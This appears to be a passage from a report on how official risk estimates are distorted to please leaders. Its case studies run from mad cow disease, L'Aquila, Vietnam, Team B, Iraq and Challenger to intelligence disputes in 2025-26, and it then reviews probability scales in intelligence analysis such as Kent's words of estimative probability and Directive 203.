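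The argument that bad news causes panic is stronger when an assessor announces a danger without saying how large it is. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, placed processed meat in its top category of carcinogens. The category reflects how sure the agency is that something can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) recounts that the announcement caused widespread alarm, largely because the agency had not made this distinction clear. A developer invites the same reaction if it says its model "may" help someone build a weapon without saying how likely that is or how much the model would help, and the remedy is to add that information.

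### Mad cow disease

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. A government-appointed working party reported in 1989 that the risk to people was remote, but warned that the implications would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers and officials then repeated the reassuring half for years. In May 1990, after a pet cat died of a similar disease, the Chief Medical Officer declared that everyone could safely eat beef, and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of the cameras.

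In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE was the most likely cause of ten cases of a new human brain disease, variant CJD. The disease has since killed nearly 180 people in Britain. The European Union banned exports of British beef within a week of the announcement.

An inquiry into the affair, led by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000 that the government had not deliberately lied. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*, ministers and civil servants had wanted to prevent a consumer panic and protect beef exports, and had followed a policy of "sedation". The inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. It found that officials had cited the working party's provisional opinion as if it were established science, and that the public felt betrayed when the announcement came.

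Its most practical criticism, which had little to do with trust, was that the government had not told the people who carried out and enforced a slaughterhouse rule that human lives might depend on it. From 1989 the rule required slaughterhouses to remove the brain, spinal cord and other risky tissue from carcasses. The people applying it also heard the reassurance meant for shoppers, which relied on their being careful. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to some carcasses.

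The government had reassured people that the disease would probably not infect humans at all, and that was wrong. "Remote" turned out to be a reasonable description of the danger to any one person, since nearly 180 deaths among some 58 million people is about one in 330,000, but nobody in 1990 could have known the toll would be so low. It is hard to say how much trust the government lost because of its reassurances, since it would probably have lost some over a fatal disease in the food supply even if it had been frank throughout.

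### The L'Aquila earthquake

Small tremors began around L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, in January 2009. A technician at a nearby physics laboratory, who had no training as a seismologist, alarmed residents by predicting strong earthquakes. Guido Bertolaso, the head of the national civil protection department, sent a commission of experts to meet in the city on 31 March. In a phone call to a local official, he called the meeting a "media operation" to reassure the public and "shut up" the technician, according to a report in Science that Kerns (2015) reposted.

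Shortly before the experts met, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said in a television interview that there was "no danger" because the small shocks were relieving seismic pressure, according to DW's *Italian court clears experts in quake trial*. Seismologists reject this reasoning because small tremors release only a tiny fraction of the energy of a large earthquake and slightly raise the chance that one will follow.

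On 6 April an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people. Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers with manslaughter. They argued that De Bernardinis's statements had persuaded residents to sleep indoors on the night of the earthquake, according to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*. In October 2012 the judge, Marco Billi, convicted all seven and sentenced them to six years in prison, two years more than the prosecutor had requested. Physics World reported that, in his 943-page explanation of the verdict, Billi criticized their "conscious and uncritical" participation in Bertolaso's media operation.

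On appeal, the scientists' lawyers argued that nobody had proved a clear causal link (Scientific American, *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*). One lawyer challenged anyone to find a reassuring word in the minutes of the meeting. Another said that informing the public was the job of De Bernardinis, the mayor and a regional councillor (*Updated: Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six*). The prosecutor replied that the experts were evading their responsibility.

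In November 2014 three appeal judges acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld the acquittals and his conviction a year later, as Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reported. Another court acquitted Bertolaso in a separate trial in 2016.

The defendants in Italy were charged with giving false reassurance, though many scientists abroad took the first verdict to mean that Italy had jailed them for failing to predict an earthquake. The courts decided who had committed a crime, but not whether experts have a duty to correct an official who misstates the risk in public. The acquittals also don't make "no danger" an accurate statement. It is uncertain how many people would have slept outside without the reassurance, since the evidence comes largely from grieving relatives' memories.

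Suppose the tremors had raised the chance of a destructive earthquake that week to 1%. In 99 of 100 such weeks, an official who said "no danger" would have seemed right, and one who urged everybody to sleep outdoors would have seemed foolish. Officials therefore learn from experience to reassure. A calibrated official would have said that a large earthquake was unlikely but more likely than usual, that nobody could rule it out, and that old masonry buildings were the main danger. Some residents would then have left their homes, which the authorities might have called panic but which would have saved lives on 6 April.

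### Readers who can punish the assessor

The participants in these experiments lost nothing from the bad news they read, and rated a stranger's trustworthiness a few minutes later. Ministers, investors and company boards have much more at stake, and they can hurt an assessor they still trust.

Assessors and their employers can suffer for a frank report even when readers trust it. A minister may resent an estimate they believe, because once it is in writing they must either take an unpopular measure or risk a later inquiry finding that they ignored a warning. An investor who reads that a developer can't rule out a catastrophic accident may sell their shares because they find the report credible. A board can also cut the risk team's budget or choose a more agreeable assessor the next year.

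Powerful readers may also value candor more than the public does. Someone deciding how much to spend on security needs to know how bad things could get, so a range is more useful to them than to a person reading about tigers. Powerful readers also read the same assessor's work for years. A director who learns that one report understated a danger can discount all the later ones, so the assessor has a reason to be honest that a single questionnaire can't measure.

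The careers of officials who delivered unwelcome estimates, and what their superiors did with those estimates, are more relevant evidence of which of these effects is stronger than newspaper readers' answers, which can't settle the question.

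## What happened when official estimates were bent to fit what leaders wanted?

In *direct politicization*, a leader who dislikes an estimate orders a different one or appoints people who will supply it. In *indirect politicization*, nobody gives an order, but analysts learn which answer their superiors want from the questions those superiors ask, how often they repeat them, and whom they stop consulting. Julia Curlee (2026) describes both from experience in *What They Want to Hear*. In Baghdad in March 2005, when she was a junior CIA analyst, a general who was about to speak to the president sat down at her laptop, deleted a graph that showed attacks rising, and told her to print the rest, which she did. She thinks direct interference is the easiest kind to recognize, because it leaves traces, and perhaps the rarest. People who give in to indirect pressure can tell themselves they simply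 changed their minds.

### Enemy strength in Vietnam, 1967

In 1967 the American military command in Saigon estimated enemy strength in South Vietnam at a little under 300,000. The CIA analysts who had studied the question thought it was nearer 500,000, and one of them, Sam Adams, thought it was 600,000. They disagreed with the command mainly about the number of irregulars, such as village militias and part-time guerrillas. The command counted 100,000 to 120,000, while CIA analysts working from captured documents estimated 250,000 to 300,000.

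Harold Ford, who had worked on Vietnam for the CIA, used its files to reconstruct the dispute in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, a history he wrote for the agency. In September 1967 the director of central intelligence, Richard Helms, sent his Vietnam adviser, George Carver, to Saigon to agree on a figure for enemy strength. Carver cabled that General William Westmoreland, the American commander, had in effect ordered his staff not to go above 300,000. The colonel who ran the count had already admitted privately that he believed the CIA's figure but had to stay under the ceiling. Westmoreland's deputy had explained in August that the command had been "projecting an image of success" and that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from a higher number.

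After three days of argument, Carver gave way. The two sides agreed on 249,000 for the enemy's forces and 85,000 for its political organization, with no figure for the irregulars. The estimate that Helms issued in November was lower, with a maximum of 208,000 troops and guerrillas. In May, his own analysts had told the State Department that the total was probably around 500,000. The previous year's estimate had been 285,000 to 305,000, so a reader comparing the two estimates would have thought the enemy had lost about a third of its strength. The drafters did explain that they had changed their categories and that the enemy's total strength was "considerably greater". But they put the numbers in the conclusions and the caveat deep in the discussion, where Ford thought senior readers were unlikely to notice it.

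A week later Westmoreland told the National Press Club that the enemy was certainly losing. On 30 January 1968, at the start of the Tet holiday, the enemy began attacks that reached 39 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals within two days.

The military ceiling was a clear case of direct politicization, but Carver's reasons for accepting it are less clear. Adams and others remembered a cable from Helms ordering Carver to settle. Carver denied receiving any order. Helms could not recall sending one, but said he had wanted the matter closed and that it "didn't mean a damn" which figures they chose. Helms was also arguing with the military and the White House over whether the bombing of North Vietnam was working, and may not have wanted a second dispute.

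Carver always defended the deal. He argued that the enemy could not follow up its offensive and so must have been about as weak as the agreed figures implied. The CIA's head of analysis called the evidence for the higher number "spongy", and one can reasonably doubt whether part-time village guards belong in a count of military forces. These would have been good reasons to give a wide range or to list the militias separately, but they don't justify a ceiling that the command had fixed before the meeting began. Colonel Daniel Graham, who argued for the ceiling in Saigon, later admitted that "of course" he had not believed the figure.

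Political pressure was only one reason that Tet surprised Washington. The CIA's Saigon station warned in December that the enemy was preparing coordinated attacks across the country. Analysts at headquarters rejected the warning because they expected a long war of attrition, and Ford does not suggest that anyone told them to reject it.

The public learned of the dispute in 1975, when Adams, who had left the CIA, described it in Harper's magazine. That December the agency's director, William Colby, answered Adams's charge of conspiracy before a House committee (*Statement by W. E. Colby Director of Central Intelligence*, 1975). Westmoreland later sued the broadcaster CBS for libel over a documentary on the subject. A huge amount of information came out at the trial in 1984 and 1985, according to the historian Edwin Moïse, and two of Westmoreland's former intelligence officers testified that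 they had known the true number was higher.

### Team B, 1976

In the mid-1970s, the pressure was for more alarming estimates. Critics of détente believed that the CIA was underrating the Soviet Union, and the president's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, wanted a rival assessment. In 1976 the CIA's director, George Bush, let teams of outsiders study the same evidence as his own analysts. The best-known team, which studied Soviet objectives, concluded that the agency had consistently underestimated them.

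The sponsors could choose the authors, so they could get this result without anyone rewriting the CIA's draft. Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* recounts a complaint by Paul Warnke, an arms-control official, that the panel consisted entirely of people "who made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm". The minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) list the historian Richard Pipes as leader and Daniel Graham, by then a general, among those attending. Graham had argued nine years earlier that the CIA had overcounted a different enemy, and he now joined a panel that accused it of underrating the Soviet Union.

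If Team B's members would have reached the same conclusion whatever the files contained, their report gave readers no information about the files. They may still have noticed a real weakness in the CIA's work. An internal CIA comment, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, called the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic" but said the central complaint was "close to the mark", because analysts did not try hard enough to understand Soviet thinking. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of the Team B report, argues that some of the faults the team identified persist.

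Later events did not bear out the panel's conclusions. Anne Cahn, who wrote a history of the episode, argued that the panel already had enough information to know that the Soviet Union was in severe decline. According to Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, she thought its members had counted missiles, tanks and soldiers while ignoring the quality of the weapons and the soldiers' morale and drinking. Newspapers reported the exercise before the end of 1976, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated. Its report, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), includes separate views.

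### Iraq's weapons, 2002

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies wrote in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint judgment, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no such weapons. In July 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that these judgments either overstated the underlying reporting or had no support in it, according to Paul Kerr's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004).

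The analysts were therefore wrong before anyone else edited their work, but later versions also sounded more certain. Business Insider quotes a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that officials dropped several qualifiers as the draft moved up the chain of command. More were missing from the public version, a white paper the CIA released a week before Congress voted on the use of force. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports that the Senate committee found the white paper left out important dissents, overstated what the agencies knew about Iraq's stockpiles and, in one place, added threatening language. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), which compared the classified and public texts, held the intelligence agencies responsible for these changes, apart from any misuse of their work by politicians.

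The white paper may not have begun as a summary. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, found a draft of this public case from July 2002, before the analysts had agreed on their findings and two months before Congress asked for the estimate that the paper supposedly summarized.

The lost caveats may have affected the vote on the war. Senator Bob Graham said he voted against it because of the dissents and conditions in the full 92-page text. But the public version did reveal some disagreement among the agencies, so it is unclear how many other members would have changed their votes. Outsiders could compare the versions only after the invasion. The White House released part of the classified estimate in July 2003, and the CIA released another version in June 2004 after a request by the National Security Archive. When AI developers publish redacted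 risk reports, the public likewise cannot compare them with the full versions.

The British government published its own dossier in September 2002 under the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, the senior officials who assess secret reports for ministers. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, examined it in an inquiry that reported in July 2004. He observed that the government gained from making clear that the committee, rather than the prime minister's office, owned the document (Salon, 2004).

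The dossier's most famous claim was that Iraq could use some of its chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The committee had drawn up the underlying assessment for military planners, who need to know the worst they might face. Butler found that the dossier repeated these precautionary judgments in shortened form, without the caveats. It thus presented an upper bound to the public as a best estimate. Before publication, some intelligence staff had objected that "we judge" was too strong and proposed "intelligence suggests".

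Butler called it "a serious weakness" that the dossier did not make the committee's warnings clear, Disarmament Diplomacy reported. He also concluded that its judgments went to the outer limits of the intelligence but not beyond them, and that the government had not deliberately tried to mislead, according to a summary by the research group BASIC (2018). An earlier inquiry by the judge Lord Hutton came closer to describing indirect politicization. The prime minister's press staff had suggested changes to the dossier's wording, and Hutton thought that the committee's chairman, John Scarlett, might have been "subconsciously influenced" by them, according to a lecture published by the British Academy.

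### Did political pressure change what the analysts believed?

The best evidence that the American estimates of Iraq's weapons were not politicized comes from the analysts who worked on them. A presidential commission led by Judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb interviewed hundreds of current and former intelligence officials. It reported in 2005 that none of these analysts said political pressure had made them change a judgment, although it added that their work environment had not encouraged skepticism. Honest error is a plausible explanation for the mistaken estimates, because Iraq had hidden a nuclear program before the 1991 war, and intelligence services in countries that opposed the 2003 invasion also believed it still had some forbidden weapons.

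The political scientist Joshua Rovner argues in *Fixing the Facts*, according to Curlee, that politicization usually starts when a leader oversells a policy in public, stakes their credibility on a threat, and then needs the intelligence to support that position. Analysts who know this may look harder for evidence of the threat and ask fewer questions about a source that confirms it. On this account, they could truthfully tell a commission that nobody had pressed them, even though politics had affected their work.

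The commission's finding is strong evidence against direct orders, since at least one of the many analysts would probably have mentioned one. It is much weaker evidence against indirect pressure, because analysts who had convinced themselves would give the same answer as those who had felt no pressure. The testimony also doesn't cover what leaders did without the analysts. Curlee describes how a Pentagon office passed raw reports directly to senior officials, and how false claims by an informant code-named Curveball reached the public while dissents stayed secret.

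An explanation that works even when every witness denies it is hard to refute, and people can abuse it. Richard Betts, another political scientist, observed that analysts and policymakers often accuse each other of politicization simply because they disagree. Showing politicization therefore requires more evidence than an estimate that was wrong and convenient. For Iraq, the best such evidence is the difference between the classified and public texts, which concerns how officials presented the judgments more than how analysts formed them. Congress and the agencies later adopted new standards for analysis.

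### Central Command and Islamic State, 2014 to 2015

United States Central Command runs American military operations in the Middle East. In 2015 one of its intelligence analysts complained to the Pentagon's inspector general that superiors were distorting reports to make the war against Islamic State seem more successful. More than 50 analysts supported the complaint, according to The Hill's *GOP*, an account of the congressional investigation that followed.

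Two investigations of the same office reached seemingly opposite conclusions. In August 2016, a task force of House Republicans reported that senior officials had regularly edited the reports line by line, and that the final versions were "consistently more optimistic" than the career analysts' work (Washington Examiner, *House GOP task force*, 2016). According to HSToday, the task force also found the command's reports too hopeful when compared with those of other agencies and with later events. In the spring of 2015, for example, the Pentagon was telling reporters that Islamic State was on the defensive while the group was preparing to take the Iraqi city of Ramadi (The Washington Times, 2016).

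In January 2017 the inspector general reported finding no misconduct and no "systematic or intentional distortion". But The Washington Times (2017) reported that half of the analysts he surveyed believed the command had distorted intelligence. According to the Washington Free Beacon, witnesses who called the assessments false could not give specific examples, though many thought the assessments were more positive than the evidence warranted.

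Both reports could be right, because the inspector general looked for false statements and deliberate wrongdoing, while the task force asked whether the finished reports were too optimistic. Small edits in one direction can add up without misconduct by anyone, as with the four reviewers who each trimmed a 20% estimate. The direction of the errors matters more than the editors' motives to a reader who wants an accurate estimate.

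The task force had motives of its own. Its members belonged to the party opposing President Obama, they published three months before a presidential election, and they relied partly on case studies they had selected. But as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Intelligence Questions* pointed out, they did not attribute the changes to the officers commanding Central Command or claim that the White House had asked for them. After the inspector general reported, House committee chairmen made a weaker claim than their task force had. They said he had confirmed an "understandable and widespread perception" of distortion, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon Watchdog Clears CENTCOM Intel Officers of 'Cooking the Books'* (2017).

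### The space shuttle Challenger, 1986

Estimates of danger can also differ widely inside an organization without anyone rewriting a draft. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the report of the commission that investigated the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that NASA staff had put the chance of losing a shuttle anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000 NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

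The shuttle's record lets us check these estimates, which isn't possible for most estimates of catastrophe. Challenger was lost on the program's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss by then was 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%, if the engineers were right, and about 1 in 4,000 if the managers were. A loss by that point was almost 900 times as likely under the engineers' figure. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about one in 68, before it retired the fleet in 2011, so even the engineers may have been slightly optimistic.

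Feynman did not claim to know why the managers' estimate of the risk was so low. Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* recounts that he wrote that they exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", whether for an internal or an external audience, and that he thought they had partly fooled themselves. Hot gas had repeatedly damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets without destroying them, and officials found this reassuring. NASA depended on Congress for money and had promised frequent, routine flights, so its managers did not need to be told that a low risk estimate would be welcome.

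The pressure became more direct the night before the launch. Engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. According to the commission, the company's managers reversed this advice at NASA's urging.

### The United States since 2025

In January 2025 the Trump administration asked the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, whether Venezuela's government had directed the gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. Curlee, who then worked at the White House and passed on the question, writes that its wording closely matched the conditions of the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. The administration wanted to use this law to deport Venezuelans quickly, so its legal case depended on the answer.

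The council concluded that the gang had not come at the government's direction. Joe Kent, an aide to the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, pressed the council to "rethink" the matter. Such a request can be proper, for instance if new evidence has arrived. CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* argues that judging a request requires looking at both its intent and its effect. The council kept its conclusion in a memo dated 7 April, which a freedom of information request soon made public.

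In May Gabbard dismissed the council's acting head, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, according to Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump's Venezuela-gang claims* (2025). She also moved the council out of the CIA and into her own office, International Business Times reported.

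A similar conflict followed in June, after American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites. President Trump said the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" them and set the program back by decades. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, estimated in a preliminary assessment that the strikes had delayed the program by months, and that Iran had moved some of its enriched uranium beforehand, CBS News reported. The assessment leaked within days. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, according to AP's *Hegseth fires general whose agency's intel assessment of U.S. strikes on Iran*.

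Curlee states as fact that Kruse lost his job over the assessment. This is likely but unproven. A defense official who confirmed his removal to The Washington Times (2025) gave no reason, and the leak may have angered the president as much as the finding did. Curlee also has a personal stake, since she says the administration fired her for being transgender. Her account of the Venezuelan assessment is more reliable because the memo and leaked emails support it.

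Trump's officials say they are the ones removing politics from intelligence. In the ODNI's *Press Releases 2025* (2025), Gabbard's office accused its predecessors of politicizing a January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. A CIA review had already found that the assessment was written on a compressed timetable and included a dubious private dossier over senior analysts' objections. Curlee accepts that these problems were real but notes that a bipartisan Senate investigation endorsed the assessment. Faults in that document also can't justify dismissing different people for a different finding.

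Neither the Venezuelan nor the Iranian assessment seems to have been softened. The dismissals are more likely to affect later assessments, when analysts decide whether to risk their careers over an unwelcome finding. In July 2026 The Atlantic reported that, in the CIA ombudsman's annual staff survey, the number of people worried about political influence on analysis had risen significantly since Trump's return, though nobody outside knew how many had answered the voluntary survey (quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026)). In November one current and two former officials told Reuters that some analysts now avoided writing assessments at odds with the White House's views, but the officials did not say on which topics (The Jerusalem Post, *US officials say intelligence sharing fractured during Trump's second term*). Three unnamed people can't establish how common this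 is, but there is little other evidence when analysts don't write their findings down.

The CIA stopped writing joint assessments with the National Intelligence Council in 2025, which reduced the number of reports that combine the agencies' views. It has resumed work on some joint assessments in recent months, according to *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026). A CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully" in the council's work.

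In July 2026 the White House bypassed the analysts by declassifying raw reports to support the president's claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election, although the agencies had jointly concluded that Beijing did not try to change the result. Curlee writes that one three-page CIA note in the release had no date, named no authoring office, and did not describe its sources. Readers therefore could not judge how much weight to give it.

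### What the cases have in common

| Case | What leaders wanted to hear | Where the estimate changed | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, 1967 | The enemy is shrinking | Negotiation between agencies | An analyst's article, then a trial |
| Team B, 1976 | The Soviet threat is growing | Choice of authors | Press reports |
| Iraq, 2002 (US) | Iraq is dangerous | Senior review and the public version | Official inquiry and declassification |
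| Iraq, 2002 (Britain) | Iraq is dangerous | The public version | Official inquiries |
| Islamic State, 2014–15 | The war is going well | Superiors' edits | An analyst's complaint |
| Challenger, 1986 | The shuttle is safe | Managers kept their own figure | The accident inquiry |
| Tren de Aragua, 2025 | Venezuela directs the gang | No known change | Information request and leaks |
| Strikes on Iran, 2025 | The sites are destroyed | No known change | Leak |

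In most of these cases, leaders had committed themselves in public before the specialists finished their work, as Rovner's account would predict. Westmoreland had claimed progress, NASA had promised routine flights, and Trump had announced that the Iranian sites were gone. The specialists' unwelcome findings would therefore have shown that the leaders had been wrong.

People who changed an estimate usually left a category out of a count, moved a caveat to the back or dropped it, or presented a worst case as the expected outcome. They seldom needed to invent anything. Investigators who looked for lies or orders often found none. The Butler review and the Pentagon's inspector general both cleared officials of deliberate deception but criticized their work.

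The specialists weren't always right. The CIA's figures for Vietnam were closer to the truth than the military's, and NASA engineers' estimates were closer than their managers'. But the analysts who wrote about Iraq's weapons were badly wrong even before anyone removed their caveats. Without interference, Congress would have received a more honest account of their doubts, but their central judgment would still have been false.

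Outsiders learned of the Vietnam dispute after almost eight years, and of the Iran assessment within days. In several cases the public found out mainly because an analyst complained or someone leaked. Other cases came to light only after disasters, so the known cases are a biased sample. When managers understate a danger and nothing goes wrong, nobody investigates what the engineers had said. We therefore can't use the known cases to work out how often officials bend estimates.

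## What did intelligence agencies change, and did it work?

In March 1951 the board that issued American intelligence estimates warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who helped run the board, what odds he'd had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the planner, because he and his colleagues had thought the phrase meant much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%, as he recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 article for the CIA's internal journal.

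This disturbed Kent more than the planner's mistake did. The board had issued 28 earlier estimates in the series, and he wondered whether its members had spent months agreeing on words without agreeing on what they meant. No attack on Yugoslavia came, but we can't tell from that whose odds were better, and nobody could have scored the board's estimate.

### The poets and the mathematicians

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to assign numbers to words that express probability. They began with eleven phrases but soon saw that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They started again from the numbers and settled on five levels of probability, from "almost certainly not" (about 7%) to "almost certain" (about 93%). They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and they ruled out modifying it with adjectives, as in "serious possibility".

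Some colleagues laughed at the scale. Others, whom Kent called the poets, argued that he was giving language a bogus precision and that phrases like "may well" conveyed a flavor that a fixed vocabulary would lose. Kent thought writers used such phrases to suggest odds without having to defend them. But he conceded that the poets had a strong point, since many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer expresses it. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, by another analyst, Wark, reports a survey of how people understood such terms. They generally agreed on "probable" and its equivalents but disagreed widely on the other terms.

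Kent gave up on printing his chart in every estimate. He could not enforce its terms on the people with the most power to soften a sentence. Even if the drafters had all obeyed it, he wrote, nobody was going to tell the director of the CIA that the revision he had just scribbled on a piece of yellow paper was not permissible.

Kent also noticed that his own scale could mislead. An analyst who sees a 30% chance of something dangerous must call it "unlikely", and most readers will find that more reassuring than the analyst intends. His remedy was to use a few more words. His office once had to produce tables of figures based on little more than assumptions. In case the tables became separated from the warnings in the text, the office overprinted them in red with an instruction not to use them without those warnings. A similar instruction might have helped when the British dossier on Iraq was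 shortened in 2002.

### Percentages at the Pentagon, 1976

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) went further than Kent. In January 1976 its analysts began adding a percentage to judgments in some of their reports, along with a letter from A to C for their confidence in the sources. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) traces the experiment to complaints by Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, about phrases such as "it is believed". Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who soon took over the agency, thought analysts could be as precise as weather forecasters.

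Wilson credited the idea to his predecessor, Daniel Graham, who had defended the military's ceiling on enemy numbers in Vietnam. Graham had also been one of Kent's most faithful followers, and had Kent's table printed inside the cover of the DIA's estimates. His career is a good reason not to expect too much from a vocabulary for probabilities, because an official can follow it strictly and still defend a number that somebody chose in advance.

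When the trial ended, the agency surveyed 750 readers. Most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages and said these increased their confidence in the agency's judgments, but few were enthusiastic about the letters. Because so few readers replied, the survey may have over-represented people who cared about the subject. In July the agency dropped the letters and extended the percentages to all major judgments in one series of reports. The practice lasted until at least August 1977, and probably in some form for another two years.

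Marchio could find no document that explains why the experiment stopped. He gives most weight to the departure of its sponsors, Ellsworth in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Eugene Tighe, who then took charge, had doubted that it was feasible or useful. Some analysts feared that a percentage would make a hunch look like a measurement. There was also little demand outside the Pentagon. In an interview study of 97 producers and users of intelligence, published in April 1977, nobody mentioned the experiment as something to copy.

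Don Mathis, an analyst who wrote some of the reports, gave a more instructive reason, which was that the agency had not consistently tracked whether its judgments came true. As a result, neither analysts nor readers could tell whether the percentages were calibrated.

### The rules written after Iraq

For most purposes, the agencies went back to expressing probabilities in words until the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons. In 2004 Congress passed a law that required regular checks on whether intelligence reports "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which the same law created to coordinate the agencies, put this requirement into practice through Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007. The first version had no scale of probabilities. Officials drafted one in 2007 and 2008, but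 nobody approved it. American analysts had no common scale until ODNI revised the directive in January 2015, half a century after Kent's article.

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of the revised directive, requires analysis to be objective, independent of political consideration, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine rules of tradecraft. Several of these rules address how officials had softened or hardened earlier estimates. Analysts must describe how good their sources are and separate evidence from assumptions. They must weigh alternative explanations, especially when an unlikely event would have grave consequences. They should not avoid a difficult judgment to reduce the risk of being wrong. They must also explain, without boilerplate, how a judgment differs from the last one on the same topic. That last rule would have been hard to meet in the 1967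 estimate on Vietnam, and it would be hard to meet for a company that publishes nearly the same verdict on one model after another.

A contributor to The Cipher Brief complains that usefulness to decision-makers comes only fifth among the nine standards, on the sixth page of eight. Analysts do need to answer questions that somebody is asking, but the more closely they work with the people who will use the answers, the better they know which answers those people would welcome.

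British analysts have a scale of their own, the Probability Yardstick. It has seven steps too, but the ranges differ:

| Kent, 1964 | Directive 203, 2015 | British yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to 5% |
| No term | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
| About even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% |
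| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% |
| No term | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% or more |

The British scale has gaps between its ranges, so an analyst who puts a danger at 22% has to move it up to "unlikely" or down to "highly unlikely". The American ranges share endpoints, so a 20% danger fits two terms. In both cases the writer can choose the more comforting term without breaking a rule. The British also kept "realistic possibility", a phrase Kent would have struck out. It means a chance of almost one in two, but a reader without the scale at hand could easily take it for one in ten.

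Neither scale covers very small risks well. The American one starts at 1% and has no term for one in a thousand, although the difference between those probabilities matters a great deal when the risk is a catastrophe. An AI company that borrowed Directive 203's vocabulary would need to add several terms for probabilities below 1%.

### Confidence without a definition

Directive 203 requires analysts to keep likelihood and analytic confidence apart. They must not put a label such as "high confidence" in the same sentence as a likelihood term. The rule dates from 2013, when Robert Cardillo, a senior ODNI official, responded to complaints from readers who could not tell what the combined statements meant.

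The directive lists factors that confidence may depend on, such as the quantity and quality of the sources, but it doesn't define the levels. According to a National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released in 2024, most agencies used the same three levels (high, moderate and low) but disagreed about when to use each. All looked mainly at the quality of the sources. Some also considered the assumptions behind the judgment, the difficulty of the question or the chance that an enemy was deceiving them. Analysts seemed to default to "moderate" for most reports. Agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018, almost four years after the revision that should have settled how to assign the levels.

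The paper argues that better guidance probably wouldn't be enough, because probability and confidence are harder to separate than the rule implies. Its example is a report that says one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow, but that the analysts have low confidence in this. That makes no sense, because nobody with poor evidence should be nearly certain. An extreme probability, including a risk rated "very low", already implies something about the evidence.

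Undefined confidence levels also make it easier to weaken an unwelcome finding. A manager who can't justify changing "likely" to "unlikely" can instead lower the confidence from high to moderate. With no agreed criteria for either level, it is very hard to show that the change was wrong.

### Do the scales work?

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the directive's seven terms on 924 people. Those who saw only the words interpreted them in line with the official ranges 32% of the time on average. Linking to the full table, or showing the range when the reader pointed at the word, did not help much. Printing the range in brackets beside the word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised the figure to 66%, a large improvement for very little effort, though about a third of interpretations still didn't match. The directive prescribes the words but does not require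 analysts to print the numbers next to them.

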